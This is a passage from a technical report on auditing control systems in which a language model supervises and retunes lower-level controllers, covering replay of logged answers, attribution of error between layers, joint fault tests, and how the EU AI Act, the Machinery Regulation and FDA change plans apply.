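If a call failed, the study's software rightly stopped the run instead of silently switching to another model or provider, so each decision came from the recorded configuration. A real plant can't simply stop whenever a call fails. If its supervisor has a backup model, each record needs to include which model made the decision.

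A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so the log should keep every answer in full. An auditor can then replay everything below the model by feeding the saved answers to the gate and the subordinate. To study the model itself, the auditor can send it the saved prompt many times and count how often each answer appears. In the distillation study, the drift appeared in six of ten runs at one operating point. If the true rate is 60%, a single rerun has a 40% chance of missing the drift, and five reruns have about a 1% chance of all missing it. For a fault that occurs once in 100 calls, the auditor needs about 300 calls to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

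Auditors can also misread identical reruns. After Rosenthal clarified the prompt, all ten runs in each condition followed the same path, apparently because the model no longer had an ambiguity to resolve. In three other conditions, gated runs ended with identical errors because the gate had replaced every proposal after the first with the specification, so the model's randomness could no longer affect the result. An auditor needs the gate's verdicts to tell these two situations apart.

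### Reasons and causes

A language model's stated reason for a choice is also generated text and may have little to do with the choice, as with the traffic supervisor, but it is still useful as a hypothesis. When the distillation supervisor kept lowering its target for the top product, its stated reason was to follow the falling purity. The experiment with the clarified prompt gave better evidence, because a drop from six drifting runs in ten to none would appear only about 1% of the time if the added instruction had no effect.

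An auditor can test other stated reasons in the same way. For the robot dog's network, the auditor could send the saved prompt 20 times unchanged and 20 times with the small signal differences replaced by large ones. If the model proposed the same settings equally often in both sets, the small differences probably didn't cause its choice.

### Find the responsible layer

The next step is to hold one layer fixed, preferably on a twin, and see whether the trouble continues. If that layer is the supervisor, the auditor should run the test twice, once with its latest setting and once with the tested default. If the supervisor has just raised the heat pump's gain to 4,300, freezing it there leaves the room temperature swinging, and the auditor could wrongly conclude that the supervisor isn't the cause.

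| With the latest setting | With the default | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble continues | Trouble stops | The latest setting doesn't suit the plant |
| Trouble stops | Trouble stops | The changes themselves, for example switching too often |
| Trouble continues | Trouble continues | The subordinate, a sensor or the plant, for example a sticking valve |
| Trouble stops | Trouble continues | The default is out of date, and the supervisor was compensating |

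If the subordinate learns, the auditor has to freeze it as well, once with its present weights and once with an older saved copy.

Replacing each layer in turn shows how much it contributed, but the layers' separate contributions may not add up to their combined effect. Rosenthal's results include all four combinations of two supervisors and two subordinates. The figures below are the total error after a 20% rise in feed flow. For runs that used the language model, they are medians.

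| | PID below | MPC below |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed targets | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Language model above | 1.020 | 0.133 |

Suppose a plant is running the worst combination, the language model over PID controllers. Replacing only the language model with fixed targets removes 0.689 of the error, and replacing only the PID controllers with the MPC removes 0.887. These reductions add up to 1.576, but replacing both removes only 1.007. An auditor who tried only the first replacement would therefore blame the language model for 68% of the removable error, while one who tried only the second would blame the PID controllers for 88%.

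Both calculations are correct. Compared with the best combination, the PID controllers alone add 0.318 to the error and the language model alone adds 0.120. The remaining 0.569, more than half of the added error, appears only when the two work together. If a contract or a court requires one figure for each layer, the auditor can average the effect of replacing that layer first and replacing it second. This assigns about 0.40 to the language model and 0.60 to the PID controllers. These averages sum to the total, but they don't show that fixing either layer alone would have removed most of the added error.

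The result also depends on whether the auditor measures absolute or relative error. The language model added more error when supervising the PID controllers than when supervising the MPC, but it multiplied the PID controllers' error by three and the MPC's by ten. Which measure matters depends on the harm, so the auditor should choose before seeing the results.

The comparison also has to change one thing at a time, and Rosenthal's probably changed more than the supervisor. When the share of the lighter liquid in the feed rose by 10%, the MPC's error was 0.0118 with fixed targets and 0.0038 with the language model. But the records of the gated runs show that the model proposed the unchanged specification every time, and the error was 0.0038 in every run with the model, gated or not. A supervisor that repeats the fixed targets can't improve on them, so something else must have differed from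 the runs without a supervisor, perhaps the MPC's tuning or how often the software sampled the error.

That casts some doubt on the 0.013 in the table, but not on the main point. If the correct figure were anywhere from 0 to 0.133, the combination would still account for at least 0.556 of the error. A cleaner test would keep all the software running and replace only the supervisor's output with constants.

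### Test the pair with faults

Testing each layer separately misses faults that spread from one layer to the other, so the two also need to be tested together. The auditor should run these joint tests on a digital twin first and decide in advance what counts as a pass.

| Fault | Test | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| False input | Show the supervisor an oscillation while the plant is steady | It makes no change, or a second sensor triggers an alarm |
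| Stuck input | Repeat the same reading for an hour | The supervisor stops making changes |
| Late measurement | Delay the subordinate's sensor by one step, then two | Deviations die away at every permitted gain |
| Late answer | Hold back the supervisor's answer until the plant has changed | The gate checks it against the plant's present state |
| Lost supervision | Disconnect the supervisor after a bad change | The setting expires and the default returns |
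| Manual control | Take over the plant for an hour | The supervisor's settings stay frozen |

The result of disconnecting the supervisor in a test can depend on when it is done. In the simple plant from earlier, the deviation grows by 10% per step when the gain is 0.1. If a supervisor that acts every ten steps chooses this gain by mistake, the deviation is 2.6 times its original size by the next decision. If the supervisor's call fails at that point, the gain stays at 0.1 and the deviation is 6.7 times its original size ten steps later. A test that disconnected the supervisor while the gain was good would not show this growth.

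Faults also occur together, and six faults make 15 pairs to test. A supervisor with random outputs needs many runs of each pair, because even if 30 runs of a test all pass, the true failure rate could be almost 10%.

The auditor should also confirm that each fault reached the plant. One of Rosenthal's five test conditions was supposed to move the target for the top product by half a percentage point, but the test software held the target at its specification, so nothing disturbed the column. Rosenthal noticed this and reported those runs as undisturbed. Under their original label, they would have looked like a perfect response to a change.

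Written predictions also help. Rosenthal predicted that the gate would block nothing under normal operating conditions. It blocked nothing in two of the five test conditions but blocked 330 proposals across the other three. Without the prediction, it would have been tempting to present those blocks as evidence that the gate was working.

### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU AI Act requires versions of several of these steps, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk, and most of those duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EUR-Lex, 2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties from August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as parts of critical infrastructure, and from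 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices.

Most systems on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, and new units of the same model share the exemption. Retuning a controller within its original limits probably wouldn't end the exemption, but replacing the supervisor's language model might.

The EU AI Act, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs. A learned tuner or a language model easily fits this definition, but a table of gains written by an engineer probably doesn't. If a conventional supervisor tunes a learned controller, the learned controller is the AI system.

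Whether a supervisor is high-risk usually depends on whether it is a "safety component". The amendment excludes AI used solely for the non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation and automation, which seems to cover many supervisors. But it includes any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. An AI supervisor that sets insulin doses clearly counts, while one that saves power in an office may not. A supervisor behind a gate is a doubtful case, because its maker could argue that the gate makes every failure harmless. Testing the supervisor and gate together would be the natural way to check that argument.

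According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Annex III list of high-risk uses also covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The supervisors for motorway ramps and the virtual power plant could qualify, but a distillation column in a chemical plant isn't on the list. The European Commission's draft guidelines give examples of what is and isn't high-risk, but the examples aren't exhaustive.

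### Logs, oversight and feedback

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, including events that help to identify risks or substantial modifications. A gain change that could endanger somebody seems clearly to qualify. But aai-institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act doesn't specify what data to record. A log of times and new values might comply, even without the old values, evidence and verdicts that an auditor needs.

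*Article 14* requires that the people responsible for human oversight be able to interpret the system's output, override or reverse it, and stop the system in a safe state. They must also stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output. The article doesn't mention tested settings, but its requirement of a safe state implies that stopping a supervisor must include a return to them.

The Act's recitals explain its purpose. One of them, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, states that a system should, where appropriate, have built-in limits that it can't override. A gate outside the supervisor would satisfy this, unlike a permitted range written only in a language model's prompt.

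Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from interaction with other systems. This clearly covers a high-risk supervisor and its subordinate and is the best legal basis for testing them together, but it sets no threshold for passing. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the article's provisions.

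The article's rule on feedback loops covers only systems that continue to learn after they enter use, and only biased outputs that influence later inputs. A supervisor that retrains itself on data from the plant it has been tuning clearly falls under the rule. The distillation supervisor might not, because its model wasn't learning, even though each target it chose affected the next reading and the result was a harmful drift. In that case, a regulator would probably have to rely on the general duty of resilience.

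### Changes fixed in advance

The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn, changes don't count as substantial if the maker decided on them in advance, had them assessed at the start and described them in the technical documentation. The 2026 amendment rewrote a different paragraph of the article and left this exception unchanged. It also didn't postpone the article, although assessments have little effect until the requirements they check apply.

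The exception clearly fits a learning supervisor whose documentation gives its permitted ranges and step limits. It less clearly covers a language model with fixed weights. The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". Taken literally, that would cover a pair of controllers in which one keeps retuning the other, even if neither updates any weights. A maker could also argue that choosing gains within an assessed range is normal operation rather than a modification. Both readings support documenting the range before the first assessment, but neither would cover a new prompt or model version that nobody had assessed.

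Under the amendment, the Act also requires the maker of a high-risk system and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access needed to comply. For a hosted language model, that agreement could include notice of updates and continued access to old versions, which would make replay much easier. Suppliers that release components publicly under open-source licences are exempt, unless the components are general-purpose models.

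### Machines that change their own behaviour

The amendment moved factory machines out of the part of the AI Act where the articles above apply directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The provisions to match include those on logging, human oversight and robustness, but not Article 43's exception for changes fixed in advance.

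The Machinery Regulation, consolidated in EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), applies from 20 January 2027 and addresses settings more directly than the AI Act does. Its requirements for control systems rule out changes to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, whether made by the machine or an operator, even while the machine is learning. This clearly covers a supervisor that changes only settings, whether or not the supervisor is AI.

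Further requirements apply to control systems with "self-evolving behaviour". Such a system must not take the machine beyond its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Software that performs a safety function must also make it possible to record data on its safety decisions and keep it for a year. A supervisor that keeps learning counts as self-evolving. A fixed language model that retunes a robot's controller is harder to classify, because the robot's behaviour keeps changing while the model stays the same. Its maker would be wise to assume that the requirements apply, since the hazard comes from the changing behaviour.

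### Change plans for medical devices in the US

US law has allowed a similar arrangement for medical devices since December 2022. A manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device, and can then make the planned changes without a new application. In guidance from December 2024, the FDA asks that plans for devices with AI software describe the changes, give the methods for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks.

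For an insulin supervisor, a plan might let the manufacturer retrain the model on new data if the new version caused no more low glucose than the current one in a fixed set of simulated patients. Extending the device from adults to children would normally fall outside such a plan, because it changes whom the device is for.

These plans clearly cover changes to the supervisor, such as a retrained model or a wider permitted range for the basal rate, but probably not each change the supervisor makes to the pump. If the FDA has reviewed software that adjusts the basal rate within a stated range, those adjustments are part of the device's normal operation. Similarly, Control-IQ needs no new approval every time it adjusts the insulin flow. If a supervisor keeps learning in use, the device itself changes, so its plan would have to cover the learning.

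The safety of updates is less certain when different companies make the supervisor and the pump. Each company can have an approved plan for updating its own product, but an update that is safe with the current version of the other product may not be safe with a later one. Each plan should therefore list the versions of the other product that the company has tested, and require retesting the pair when either changes.
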